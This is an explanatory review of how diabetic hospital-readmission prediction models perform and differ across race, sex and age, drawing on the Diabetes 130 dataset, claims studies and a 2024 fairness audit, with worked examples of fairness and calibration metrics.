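# Racial, gender and age disparities in hospital readmission prediction for diabetic patients

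## What does a diabetic readmission model predict, and how is a disparity measured?

A diabetic readmission model estimates the chance that a patient with diabetes will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The stay that has just ended is called the index admission. Hospitals use the estimates to choose which patients get extra help at home. That help is scarce, and if a model misses high-risk patients more often in one group than in another, it can go to the wrong people. To measure disparities by race, sex and age, researchers compare how often each group returns to hospital and how often the model is wrong about each group.

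Kukde, Chakraborty and Shah (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Recent Studies on Hospital Readmissions*, report that US hospitals discharged over eight million patients with diabetes in 2018, about 30 per cent of all discharges. Diabetes with complications ranked third among the main diagnoses behind adult readmissions within 30 days. They also cite an estimate that readmissions of all kinds cost Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, $26 billion a year. Readmitted patients face a second illness and a second bill, and often believe that better-timed discharge or proper follow-up would have prevented both.

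US hospitals also have a financial reason to reduce readmissions. Since 2012, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut Medicare payments by up to 3 per cent for hospitals with more 30-day readmissions than expected for their mix of patients. It first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and later added chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, hip and knee replacement and coronary bypass surgery. Diabetes is not on the list, but patients with diabetes count towards the penalty when they are admitted for a listed condition, and many are admitted with heart trouble. The survey *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission* (2021) cites evidence that readmissions after a heart attack fell by similar amounts among Black and non-Black patients under the programme, which suggests that the penalties neither widened nor closed the racial gap for that condition.

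A model's warning usually leads to modest interventions. Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction*, mention telehealth visits, pharmacy consultations and home-care referrals. Salim and Ibrahim (2026), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, add fuller discharge planning, case management and a check of the patient's medicines. In practice, this can mean a bedside visit from a discharge nurse or a phone call a few days later. *The Diabetes Transition of Hospital Care (DiaTOHC) Pilot Study*, a small trial of one such programme, found similar readmission rates with and without it.

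### From the record to the flag

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman is admitted through the emergency room with heart failure and goes home after five days. Her record at discharge lists her age, her diagnoses, the number of laboratory tests and medicines she received, whether her insulin dose changed, and her two hospital admissions in the previous year. Software turns each entry into a number, called a predictor. The predictors that describe her earlier hospital, emergency and outpatient visits are known as prior utilisation, and they usually affect the prediction most.

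The simplest common model, logistic regression, multiplies each predictor by a fitted weight and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted risk, each x is a predictor and each b is a weight. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) fitted a model to hospital records of patients with diabetes. The largest weight was 0.38, for each inpatient admission in the preceding year, which multiplies the odds of return by about 1.46. If the woman's risk would have been 9 per cent with no earlier admissions, her odds would have been 0.099. Her two admissions raise the odds to about 0.21, so her score is a risk of 17.5 per cent.

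The hospital then sets a threshold. The software flags the woman as high risk if the threshold is 10 per cent but not if it is 20 per cent, even though her predicted risk is the same. Patro and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the sum of the model's success rates among patients who return and among those who do not. A hospital with a single discharge nurse might instead flag as many patients as the nurse can see. With a 10 per cent threshold, Salim and Ibrahim's model flagged about half of all encounters and caught roughly 72 per cent of the returns.

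Other models produce the same kind of score in different ways. LASSO is logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero. Naive Bayes combines the predictors as if they were independent of one another given the outcome. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Gradient boosting, best known through the program XGBoost, grows trees in sequence so that each one corrects the errors of the earlier trees. A neural network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums. A stacking ensemble feeds the outputs of several models into a final model.

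### The Diabetes 130 dataset

Much of the published work uses one public dataset, Diabetes 130. Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014) built it for *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, to study whether patients who get a blood test of long-term sugar control are readmitted less often. Fairness researchers later adopted it, and Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) include it in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a survey of more than two hundred fairness datasets.

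The records come from Health Facts, a database to which hospitals using the Cerner record system contributed voluntarily. Strack and colleagues took ten years of it, 1999 to 2008, from 130 US hospitals and hospital networks. They kept an encounter if it met five conditions:

- it was an inpatient stay;
- staff had entered some form of diabetes as a diagnosis;
- it lasted between 1 and 14 days;
- it included laboratory tests;
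- it included medication.

The selection criteria left 101,766 encounters from 71,518 patients. Diabetes did not have to be the reason for admission, and usually was not. In the smaller set that Strack and colleagues analysed, circulatory disease was the main diagnosis in 30.6 per cent of stays and diabetes in 8.2 per cent.

The outcome field has three values: "<30" for a return within 30 days, ">30" for a later return, and "No" for no recorded return. *Identifying Diabetic Patients with High Risk of Readmission* (2016) counts 11,357, 35,545 and 54,863 encounters in these categories, respectively. Most studies of 30-day readmission merge the last two values into a negative class, so about one encounter in nine is positive. The label includes both planned and unplanned returns, as Salim and Ibrahim point out. Health Facts also did not capture care outside a patient's own hospital network,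 so a patient readmitted in a different network can appear under "No".

Race is recorded as Caucasian, African American, Hispanic, Asian or other, with about 2 per cent of values missing. The sex field, labelled "gender", holds male, female or unknown. Age is recorded in ten-year bands.

Two features of the file can distort almost any analysis. Some patients appear many times, and their rows resemble each other, which violates ordinary logistic regression's assumption that observations are independent. Some encounters also ended in death or discharge to a hospice. A patient who died cannot be readmitted, so a "No" for readmission in that case does not reflect good care or good health. Strack and colleagues therefore kept only each patient's first encounter and removed deaths and hospice discharges, which left 69,984 patients.

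Later researchers who followed the same rule on the public file got slightly different totals. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, ended with 69,973 patients and Ebrahim with 69,987. The order of the steps probably explains most of the difference, since patients who died during their first recorded stay drop out at a different point from those who died during a later one. The rule has a larger effect on the readmission rate, which is 11.2 per cent over all encounters but about 9 per cent over first encounters, because patients who keep returning account for many rows of the full file.

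Strack and colleagues give these group sizes and crude rates, meaning rates with no adjustment for age or illness:

| Race as recorded | Patients | Share of patients | Readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 52,300 | 74.7% | 9.5% |
| African American | 12,626 | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| Other | 3,138 | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| Missing | 1,920 | 2.7% | 7.5% |

"Other" here includes Hispanic and Asian patients. Hispanic patients make up about 2 per cent of the data in *Equity in Healthcare* (2024), which compares models across racial groups, and Asian patients about 1 per cent. In Strack and colleagues' data, 53 per cent of patients are women and two thirds are over 60.

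The file's last records predate the penalty programme by four years, so Salim and Ibrahim call their model a historical artefact.

### How accurate careful models are

The usual measure of a model's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a random readmitted patient above a random patient who was not readmitted. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two readmitted patients score 0.20 and 0.08, and three who were not readmitted score 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The readmitted patient scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

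That is about the best result models get on Diabetes 130. Several 2026 analyses used the file under different rules. Ebrahim fitted a logistic model to half the patients and tested it on the other half. Nakatani and Hashimoto compared logistic regression, LASSO and a random forest. Patro and colleagues used XGBoost, as did Salim and Ibrahim. Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, used gradient boosting and asked how much better any model could do. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, gave four AI agents, which write and revise modelling code on their own, twelve hours for each attempt at the task.

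| Study | Encounters and split | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ebrahim | One per patient, deaths removed | 0.60 |
| Nakatani and Hashimoto | One per patient, deaths removed | 0.618 to 0.621 |
| Patro and colleagues | All encounters, no patient in both training and test data | 0.648 |
| Salim and Ibrahim | All encounters, same patient possible in both | 0.664 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Deaths removed, no patient in both | 0.669 |
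| Zhou and colleagues | No patient in both | 0.676 on average |

The studies that kept one encounter per patient report the lowest figures. A likely reason is that this rule removes much of the information in the best predictor, inpatient admissions in the previous year. That predictor is zero for 88 per cent of the patients in Ebrahim's study. The figures between 0.65 and 0.68 are a better guide for a hospital that scores every discharge, including those of repeat patients.

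Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the recorded variables, rather than the algorithms, set this limit. They estimate that the highest balanced accuracy attainable from these variables is 0.6225, and their best model reached 0.6223. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of readmitted patients whom the model flags and the share of other patients whom it leaves unflagged. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they derived the ceiling from the probabilities that fitted models produced. A model with well-calibrated probabilities tends to reach such a ceiling even if it fails to capture some of the information in the data. They also describe the figure as a lower bound, since it was still rising slowly as they added training data. The small differences between methods are better evidence for their argument. Three different algorithms in Nakatani and Hashimoto's test finished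 within 0.003 of each other, and agents free to try any approach gained less than 0.01 over a standard boosted model.

Some papers report far higher numbers, which can result from including the same patients in both the training and test data, or from testing on the training data itself. The patient overlap seems to have little effect on boosted trees with this file, since Salim and Ibrahim allowed it and scored no higher than Chowdhury and colleagues, who did not. Salim and Ibrahim's abstract gives an AUROC of 0.688 beside the 0.664, but they got the higher figure by retraining a model on the whole file and scoring it on the same data.

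Resampling can distort test results much more. Because readmissions are rare, many researchers balance the data with SMOTE, which creates artificial readmitted patients by interpolating between real ones. This is legitimate when applied only to the training data. If researchers apply it before separating the training and test data, the test set contains many artificial patients built partly from training patients, and its readmission rate no longer resembles any hospital's.

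The most common mistake is to judge a model by its accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right. Since 88.8 per cent of encounters are negative, a rule that flags nobody is 88.8 per cent accurate. Salim and Ibrahim cite a random forest study on this file with an accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of readmissions caught. Salim and Ibrahim's own model had an F1 of 0.27 for readmitted patients. If the random forest study averaged its F1 over both outcomes in proportion to their size, a rule that flags nobody would have scored about 0.84. The random forest may still have been useful, but these two scores are not enough to show it.

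### Measuring a disparity

An outcome disparity is a difference between groups in how often patients return to hospital. A prediction disparity is a difference between groups in how often, or in what way, a model is wrong. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model can have very different error rates for two groups with identical readmission rates.

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, and applies the same model and threshold to all of them.

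| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and readmitted (TP) | 36 | 30 |
| Not flagged but readmitted (FN) | 24 | 30 |
| Flagged but not readmitted (FP) | 189 | 70 |
| Not flagged and not readmitted (TN) | 351 | 270 |
| All patients (N) | 600 | 400 |

Every threshold-based measure in this field comes from those four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | 10% | 15% |
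| Flagging rate | (TP + FP) / N | 37.5% | 25% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 40% | 50% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 35% | 20.6% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 16% | 30% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 84% | 70% |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 6.4% | 10% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 64.5% | 75% |

Group B's readmission rate is five percentage points higher than group A's, which is the outcome disparity shown in the first row. Yet the model flags group B less often and misses half of its readmissions, compared with 40 per cent of group A's. The false negative rate matters most for patients who needed a nurse's call and never got one. Many papers report the same information as sensitivity (one minus the false negative rate) or specificity (one minus the false positive rate).

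Other rows seem to favour group B. Its flags are correct nearly twice as often, and the model's accuracy is over ten points higher there. Both differences arise largely because the model flags few people in group B. Since most people are not readmitted, most of its predictions there are correct. Comparing only accuracy would therefore suggest that the model serves group B better.

The disparate impact ratio divides one group's flagging rate by the other's. Raza (2022), in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting, Diagnosing, and Mitigating Health Disparities*, writes it as

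Pr(ŷ = 1 | g₁) / Pr(ŷ = 1 | g₂)

where ŷ = 1 stands for the favourable prediction, g₁ is the disadvantaged group and g₂ the advantaged one. A convention from US employment law, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a violation. With B as g₁ the ratio is 25 / 37.5, or 0.67, so the model fails. The calculation depends on counting a flag as a benefit. That is reasonable if a flag brings a home visit, and less so if it brings only a longer stay. The ratio also ignores who actually returned. A perfect model would flag 15 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A, for a ratio of 1.5, so a ratio of exactly 1 is no sign of accuracy when base rates differ.

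Equalized odds does take outcomes into account. It requires both groups to have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate:

Pr(ŷ = 1 | y, A) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | y, B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

where y is 1 for patients who return and 0 for those who do not. The invented model fails on both counts, by 10 points on false negatives and by about 14 on false positives. Repairing that would not make every row of the table equal. If group B had group A's error rates, its positive predictive value would be 23 per cent, still above group A's 16, simply because more of its patients return.

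Calibration concerns the score itself, before any threshold. Among patients given a 12 per cent risk, about 12 per cent should return, and this should hold within each group as well as overall:

Pr(y = 1 | score = p, group) = p

If the invented model's scores averaged 12 per cent in both groups, they would match the hospital's overall readmission rate but overstate group A's risk by two percentage points and understate group B's by three. The expected calibration error summarises calibration in one number. It is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across bins of patients with similar scores, weighted by the number of patients in each bin.

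A model with a good AUROC can still be poorly calibrated. Zhou and colleagues found two agent-built models for Diabetes 130 with nearly identical AUROCs, 0.670 and 0.671, but calibration errors of 0.006 and 0.154. Across their benchmark, large calibration errors often came from methods that give extra weight to rare outcomes without correcting the resulting probabilities. Ebrahim's simpler model had a much smaller error. For the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, the average prediction was 16.9 per cent and the observed rate was 15.2 per cent. Researchers can calculate both AUROC and calibration separately for each group, and a model may rank patients equally well in two groups but underestimate risk in one of them.

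All of these figures are estimates, and those for small groups rest on few encounters. Asian patients make up about 1 per cent of the Diabetes 130 data, so a test set of 20,000 encounters would include about 200 of theirs. At the dataset's overall readmission rate, about 22 of those would end in readmission, and the group's false negative rate would rest on those 22 alone. If the true rate were 40 per cent, chance alone could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

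## Are diabetic patients readmitted at different rates by race, sex and age?

In the most detailed US study, the unadjusted 30-day readmission rate was two percentage points higher for Black patients with diabetes than for white patients. Sex made almost no difference, and younger adults were readmitted slightly more often than older adults with the same illnesses. Results differ in other datasets, especially on race. In the Diabetes 130 data that Strack and colleagues analysed, white patients had a slightly higher unadjusted rate than Black patients.

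Rodriguez-Gutierrez, Herrin and colleagues (2019), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in 30-Day Hospital Readmissions Among US Adults*, used insurance claims from 2009 to 2014 to study 272,758 adults with private insurance or Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. These adults had 467,324 index admissions. One person could have several, as long as there was no other hospital stay in the 30 days before each one. The outcome was an unplanned readmission for any cause. They excluded returns within a day of discharge because these might have been continuations of the original stay.

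White patients were readmitted after 10.2 per cent of index admissions, Black patients after 12.2 per cent, Hispanic patients after 10.9 per cent and Asian patients after 9.9 per cent. Black patients also had more index admissions each, an average of 1.83 compared with 1.70 for white patients. Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate a higher risk of readmission from a higher risk of needing hospital care in the first place.

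Black and white patients also differed in health, income and the type of hospital they used. Heart failure was on record at 36 per cent of Black patients' admissions and 31 per cent of white patients', and kidney disease at 27 per cent and 22 per cent. Household income was below $40,000 for 56 per cent of Black patients' admissions and 40 per cent of white patients'. Black patients went to academic hospitals more often than white patients did.

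### Adjusting the Black-white gap

Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues fitted five logistic regressions to find out which of these differences mattered. Each regression kept the earlier variables and added a new set. An odds ratio of 1.15 means that a Black patient's odds of readmission were 15 per cent higher than those of a white patient with the same values on every other variable in the model.

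| Variables in the model | Black-white odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, year and a hospital effect | 1.15 | 1.12–1.18 |
| Plus illnesses, complications and insulin use | 1.10 | 1.07–1.13 |
| Plus length of stay, earlier admissions and whether the stay was planned | 1.07 | 1.04–1.10 |
| Plus household income | 1.06 | 1.03–1.09 |
| Plus hospital ownership, teaching status, location and size | 1.05 | 1.02–1.08 |

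If a white patient's risk of readmission is 10.2 per cent, a comparable Black patient's risk is 11.6 per cent at an odds ratio of 1.15 and 10.7 per cent at a ratio of 1.05. On the regression's logarithmic scale, clinical factors account for about a third of the initial excess, the details of the stay for about a fifth, and income and hospital characteristics for roughly 7 per cent each, leaving a little over a third.

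Those shares depend on the order of the steps. Poorer patients tend to have more complications, so the clinical variables, which enter the model before income, already account for part of its effect. Income's share would probably have been larger if it had been entered first. The last two steps are also barely larger than rounding error.

Where patients were treated probably matters more than the final step suggests. The odds ratio falls from 1.22 in the crude rates to 1.15 in the first model, before that step. Age and sex can explain little of this fall, since Black patients were on average only 1.6 years younger and sex hardly affected risk. But the first model also gives each hospital its own baseline risk, which moves the comparison towards patients in the same hospital. Black patients more often went to large and academic hospitals, where readmission was more common for everyone, and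 this probably explains most of the fall.

Adjustment cannot show whether a difference is fair. Kidney disease and earlier admissions predict readmission, but both can result from years of poor diabetes care. A model that holds them constant removes from its estimate any disparity that arose through them. The remaining 1.05 does not measure discrimination either, because insurance claims do not record access to a family doctor, health literacy or help at home, and any of these could account for it.

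Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues then compared groups with a method that economists devised to study wage gaps. They fitted a model to white patients alone, using the clinical and admission variables, and applied it to everyone to get an expected number of readmissions for each group. They divided the observed number by the expected number. A ratio of 1.11 for Black patients means they had 11 per cent more readmissions than the model predicts for white patients with the same recorded illnesses and stays.

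| Setting | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $40,000 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Non-teaching hospital | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Academic hospital | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| 400 beds or more | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Rural hospital | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that low income raised readmission risk disproportionately for Black and Hispanic patients, but their figures give this little support for Black patients. The Black ratio is 9 per cent above the white ratio in the lowest income band and 10 per cent above it in the highest, because white patients' readmissions also fall with income. The gap between Hispanic and white patients seems to close as income rises. The Hispanic ratio is 9 per cent above the white ratio in the lowest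 band and 3 per cent below it in the highest, although the estimate for high earners is imprecise.

Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues also list rural hospitals as an exception to the general pattern, where Black patients had fewer readmissions than expected. But White patients there were even further below the expected number, so the relative gap is about the same as elsewhere. The figure for Black patients is also based on only 1,283 admissions. Because the gap persists at nearly every income level and in nearly every kind of hospital, it is hard to attribute to poverty alone or to a few bad hospitals.

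### No clear racial gap in an Alabama health system

McDaniel and Chou (2022), in *Clinical risk factors and social needs of 30-day readmission among patients*, looked at the Deep South, where diabetes is unusually common and earlier research was thin. They used the records of one urban health system from 2016 to 2020, with 26,332 adults and 42,126 index admissions. Patients returned within 30 days after 15.21 per cent of them. The counts in their table give these rates by race:

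| Race as recorded | Index admissions | Returned within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| White | 21,544 | 15.2% |
| Black | 17,478 | 15.6% |
| Asian | 884 | 16.2% |
| Hispanic | 634 | 14.0% |
| Other or unknown | 1,586 | 10.5% |

McDaniel and Chou report a highly significant association between race and readmission (p < 0.001), but nearly all of it comes from patients of other or unknown race, shown in the last row. The chi-square test they used compares each group's count with the count expected at the overall rate, and adds up the discrepancies. Patients of other or unknown race had 167 readmissions rather than the expected 241, and this shortfall accounts for about 89 per cent of the test statistic. Without this group the p-value would be about 0.5, so chance could easily produce the differences among the other four groups.

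The low rate in the last row, for patients with no recorded race, may have more to do with record-keeping than with race. Staff have fewer chances to fill in a missing entry for a patient who comes only once. This group also had the lowest rate in Strack and colleagues' data.

After adjustment for illness, insurance, laboratory results and details of the stay, Black patients in Alabama had lower odds of readmission than white patients, with an odds ratio of 0.888 (95 per cent interval 0.833 to 0.946). The national claims study found higher odds for Black patients, and the two intervals are far apart. The unadjusted rates in Alabama were almost equal, so the adjusted figure implies that Black patients there had more of the recorded risk factors but were readmitted about as often.

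They may have recovered better than their records predicted, returned to hospitals outside the system, or stayed at home when they needed care. The data cannot show which. When McDaniel and Chou added eight social measures to the model, including housing, employment and alcohol use, the odds ratio moved only to 0.875. But between 40 and 98 per cent of the values for these measures were missing and had to be estimated statistically, so this was a weak test of whether social conditions matter.

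### Sex and age

Sex differences in readmission for any cause are small in both studies. Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues found an adjusted odds ratio of 1.01 for women compared with men (0.99 to 1.03). In Alabama, women were readmitted after 15.1 per cent of admissions and men after 15.3 per cent.

When other studies find a difference between men and women, men usually have the higher risk. McDaniel and Chou summarise a 2020 meta-analysis of 18 studies that found this pattern. *Predicting Hospital Readmission in Medicaid Patients With Diabetes* (2023) found it too, among patients in seven US states on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In Poland, *Predictors of Rehospitalization and Mortality in Diabetes-Related Hospital Admissions* examined 69,239 diabetes-related stays in 2017 and found more readmissions among men within 90 days.

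The difference by age depends on whether the comparison adjusts for patients' health and past admissions. In the national claims study, patients aged 65 and over had 10 per cent lower odds of readmission than those under 45 with the same illnesses, length of stay and history of admissions. But older patients are usually sicker. In the same model, heart failure multiplies the odds by 1.29 and kidney disease by 1.23. A 75-year-old with both therefore has odds about 43 per cent higher than an otherwise similar 40-year-old with neither (0.90 × 1.29 × 1.23 = 1.43).

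In the Alabama records, patients who were readmitted were on average 60.0 years old and the rest were 60.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. After McDaniel and Chou adjusted for illness, the odds of readmission were half a per cent lower for each additional year of age, or about 14 per cent lower over 30 years. Deaths soon after discharge can further lower the oldest patients' readmission rate.

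Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that younger adults find it harder to manage a chronic illness alongside study, work, young families and uncertain insurance. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with claims data. The adjusted result also doesn't show which patients a hospital will see most often. A nurse planning follow-up calls cares about total risk, including the risk from old age and heart failure.

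The relationship between age and readmission varies by sex and between studies. In the Medicaid study, the readmission rate rose until about age 20 for men and about 65 for women, then gradually declined for both. A model with only a linear term for age would miss this rise and fall, and one without an interaction between age and sex would average two quite different curves. In the Polish data, patients over 50 had 13 per cent lower odds of readmission than those aged 35 or under. *A nomogram incorporating nutritional risk for predicting 31-day unplanned readmission in adults*, published in 2026, found no age difference in 1,139 patients with type 2 diabetes, with an average age of 63 both for those who were readmitted and for those who were not.

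Kukde and colleagues reviewed 21 US studies and found that age was a significant factor in 18, sex in 14 and race in 10. Several of the 21 studies used the Nationwide Readmissions Database, a large federal collection of discharge records that has no race field, so the lower count for race does not show that race matters less.

### Returns for diabetes itself

All-cause readmission includes returns for pneumonia, falls and failed surgery. Racial gaps differ when researchers count only readmissions for diabetes complications, many of which good outpatient care could prevent.

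In 2005, Jiang, Andrews and colleagues compared diabetic patients' readmissions by race, using 1999 hospital records from five states. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the federal body where they worked, summarised the results in *Black and Hispanic patients are more likely to be readmitted to hospitals*. After adjustment for patient and hospital characteristics, Hispanic patients were more likely than white patients to return within six months under Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance. Black patients had a higher risk than white patients only among those with Medicare. Both gaps were clearer at six months than at 30 days.

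The reasons for readmission also differed among Medicare patients. Black and Hispanic patients came back more often with acute complications and damage to small blood vessels, such as kidney disease, while White patients came back more often with heart attacks and strokes. AHRQ took this as a sign that the disparity came more from care after discharge than from care in hospital. The longer time window fits that interpretation, because the quality of a hospital stay should matter most in the first weeks. But Jiang and colleagues had only hospital records, so they inferred the state of outpatient care from its apparent results.

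Later data on emergency visits show a similar pattern. *Trends and Race/Ethnic Disparities in Diabetes-Related Hospital Use in Medicaid Enrollees* tracked preventable diabetes visits in nine states. Black enrollees' rate was 1.4 times the white rate in 2008 and 1.73 times in 2017. These rates include visits that did not follow a hospital admission, so they do not measure readmission. Everyone in the comparison had Medicaid, so equal insurance coverage evidently did not lead to equal control of the disease.

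Researchers have followed diabetic ketoacidosis more closely than any other complication of diabetes. It is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, caused by a lack of insulin, and mainly affects people with type 1 diabetes. Hafeez Shaka and colleagues analysed US discharge records for 2017 (reported in HealthDay, 2021). Of 91,401 adults with type 1 diabetes who left hospital alive after ketoacidosis, 20.2 per cent returned within 30 days. Women's readmission rate was 14 per cent higher than men's, whereas among diabetic patients as a whole the rate is usually higher for men.

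The sex difference is larger among patients who are readmitted repeatedly. Between 2010 and 2015, US women with type 1 diabetes had 40 per cent higher odds than men of four or more ketoacidosis readmissions in a calendar year. The odds were 7 per cent lower for each additional year of age, making them roughly half as high for a patient ten years older. Proposed explanations for the sex difference include women skipping insulin to avoid gaining weight and neglecting their own health while caring for others, but discharge records cannot confirm either.

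Evidence on ketoacidosis readmission by race comes mainly from children. Kelly Bergmann and colleagues, in *Association of Neighborhood Resources and Race and Ethnicity With Readmissions*, studied 72,726 ketoacidosis encounters at 49 US children's hospitals. Children returned with ketoacidosis within 30 days of 4.0 per cent of encounters and within a year of 24.5 per cent. Black children had a higher risk of return, according to Children's Minnesota (2022), where Bergmann works.

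The children's rate of 4.0 per cent is much lower than the adult rate, partly because it counts only readmissions for ketoacidosis, while the adult rate counts readmissions for any cause. In the 2018 national records, 19.4 per cent of adults with type 1 diabetes were readmitted after ketoacidosis, and about 65 per cent of those readmissions were for ketoacidosis again. If only those were counted, the adult rate would be about 12.6 per cent, which is still about three times the children's rate.

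Race, sex and age may matter less for readmission than circumstances that few datasets record. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* (Soleim, Løvås and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten years of admissions at a Norwegian university hospital. Of 178 adults, 40 were admitted more than once. Patients with a psychiatric illness had 2.8 times the odds of repeated admission, and those on disability benefits had 4.9 times the odds. Because the sample was small, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 15.5, but even 1.6 exceeds every adjusted racial difference in the national claims study.

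### Why the studies disagree

Readmission rates differ more between studies than between racial groups within any one study. The rate depends on which patients a study includes. In *Hospital Readmission Risk and Risk Factors of People*, Rubin, Maliakkal and colleagues (2023) found that 22.2 per cent of patients at one Boston hospital were readmitted when diabetes was the main diagnosis for their stay, compared with 16.2 per cent when it was a secondary one.

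| Study | Patients | What counted as a return | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Private insurance or Medicare Advantage | Unplanned, any cause, 30 days | 10.7% |
| McDaniel and Chou | One Alabama health system | Any cause, 30 days | 15.2% |
| Rubin and colleagues | One Boston hospital | Any cause, same hospital, 30 days | 16.2% or 22.2% |
| *Predicting Hospital Readmission in Medicaid Patients With Diabetes* | Medicaid, seven states | Any cause, 30 days | 22.8% |

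Insurance probably explains much of the variation in readmission rates. In Alabama, patients on Medicaid were readmitted after 18.4 per cent of hospital stays, and those with private insurance after 12.8 per cent. This gap was about fifteen times the gap between Black and white patients. Patients who paid for themselves were readmitted after 11.6 per cent of stays. Rubin and colleagues also found lower readmission among the uninsured, and suspect that these patients put off care to avoid the bill.

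Rodriguez-Gutierrez and colleagues think their study understates the racial disparity because it left out people without insurance, a group in which Black Americans are over-represented. Excluding them may well hide unmet need. But a low readmission rate can mean either that patients are well or that they cannot afford to come back. If uninsured patients stay away from hospital, adding them to the data could make the recorded gap smaller while the real difference in health grew.

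Readmission rates also vary by state, from 14.2 to 31.6 per cent in the Medicaid study. If racial groups are spread unevenly across states, a national comparison mixes differences between races with differences between states. The Medicaid study could not examine this, because it had data on race for only three of its seven states and its model left race out.

The definition of readmission can change the measured rate, even for the same patients. *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons*, a 2026 study of type 2 diabetes, counts a return only if the patient comes back to the same hospital with diabetes as the main diagnosis. Under that rule, a woman treated for high blood sugar who returns a week later with heart failure is not counted as readmitted. Brandt, Ding and Dickinson (2015), in *Methodological Effects on the Measurement of Repeat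 Hospitalizations*, found that rates of potentially preventable readmission varied with the method of measurement, and attributed inconsistencies between earlier studies to this. Racial comparisons are especially vulnerable to this problem. If one group more often uses several hospitals, or more often returns for kidney failure than for a stroke, the choice of what to count can widen, close or reverse the gap.

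## What did the main audit by race, sex and age find, and do its figures hold up?

The main audit of diabetic readmission models found little difference between women and men or between the two largest racial groups, but a very large difference by age. The researchers' preferred model missed 93 per cent of early readmissions among patients under 40, but only 11 per cent among those aged 60 to 79. A hospital should not expect the same figures, because the researchers left out everyone who never came back to hospital, and their published error rates imply a mix of patients that does not match the records they describe.

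Zainab Al-Zanbouri, Gauri Sharma and Shaina Raza published the audit, *Equity in Healthcare*, in March 2024. Later work on the same dataset, the most recent from November 2026, also finds almost no gap by sex, but it finds a much smaller gap by age than the audit did.

### Four models and eleven groups

Al-Zanbouri and colleagues trained four models on the Diabetes 130 dataset: Naive Bayes, a generalized linear model (in effect, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights), gradient boosting with 100 trees, and a neural network with three hidden layers. They counted readmission within 30 days as the positive outcome and calculated error rates for each sex, five racial categories and four age bands. Gradient boosting had the highest overall accuracy, 82.2 per cent, and the lowest false discovery rate for both sexes. The researchers called it the "most equitable model overall".

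These are its results:

| Group | Share of records | Flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 54% | 37% | 32% | 5% | 7% |
| Men | 46% | 37% | 30% | 5% | 6% |
| African American | 19% | 37% | 30% | 5% | 8% |
| Caucasian | 77% | 36% | 32% | 5% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 2% | 39% | 32% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian | 1% | 58% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 1% | 50% | 27% | 11% | 8% |
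| Under 40 | 11% | 4% | 93% | 3% | 54% |
| 40–59 | 27% | 29% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| 60–79 | 35% | 66% | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| 80–99 | 26% | 19% | 54% | 1% | 3% |

The model missed about three in ten early readmissions among women, men, and African American, Caucasian and Hispanic patients alike. It seems to do much better for Asian patients, but there are too few of them to support a comparison.

The results by age were very different. The model flagged two thirds of patients aged 60 to 79 and caught nearly all of their early readmissions. It flagged one in 25 patients under 40 and caught almost none of theirs. It also missed more than half of the early readmissions among patients over 80.

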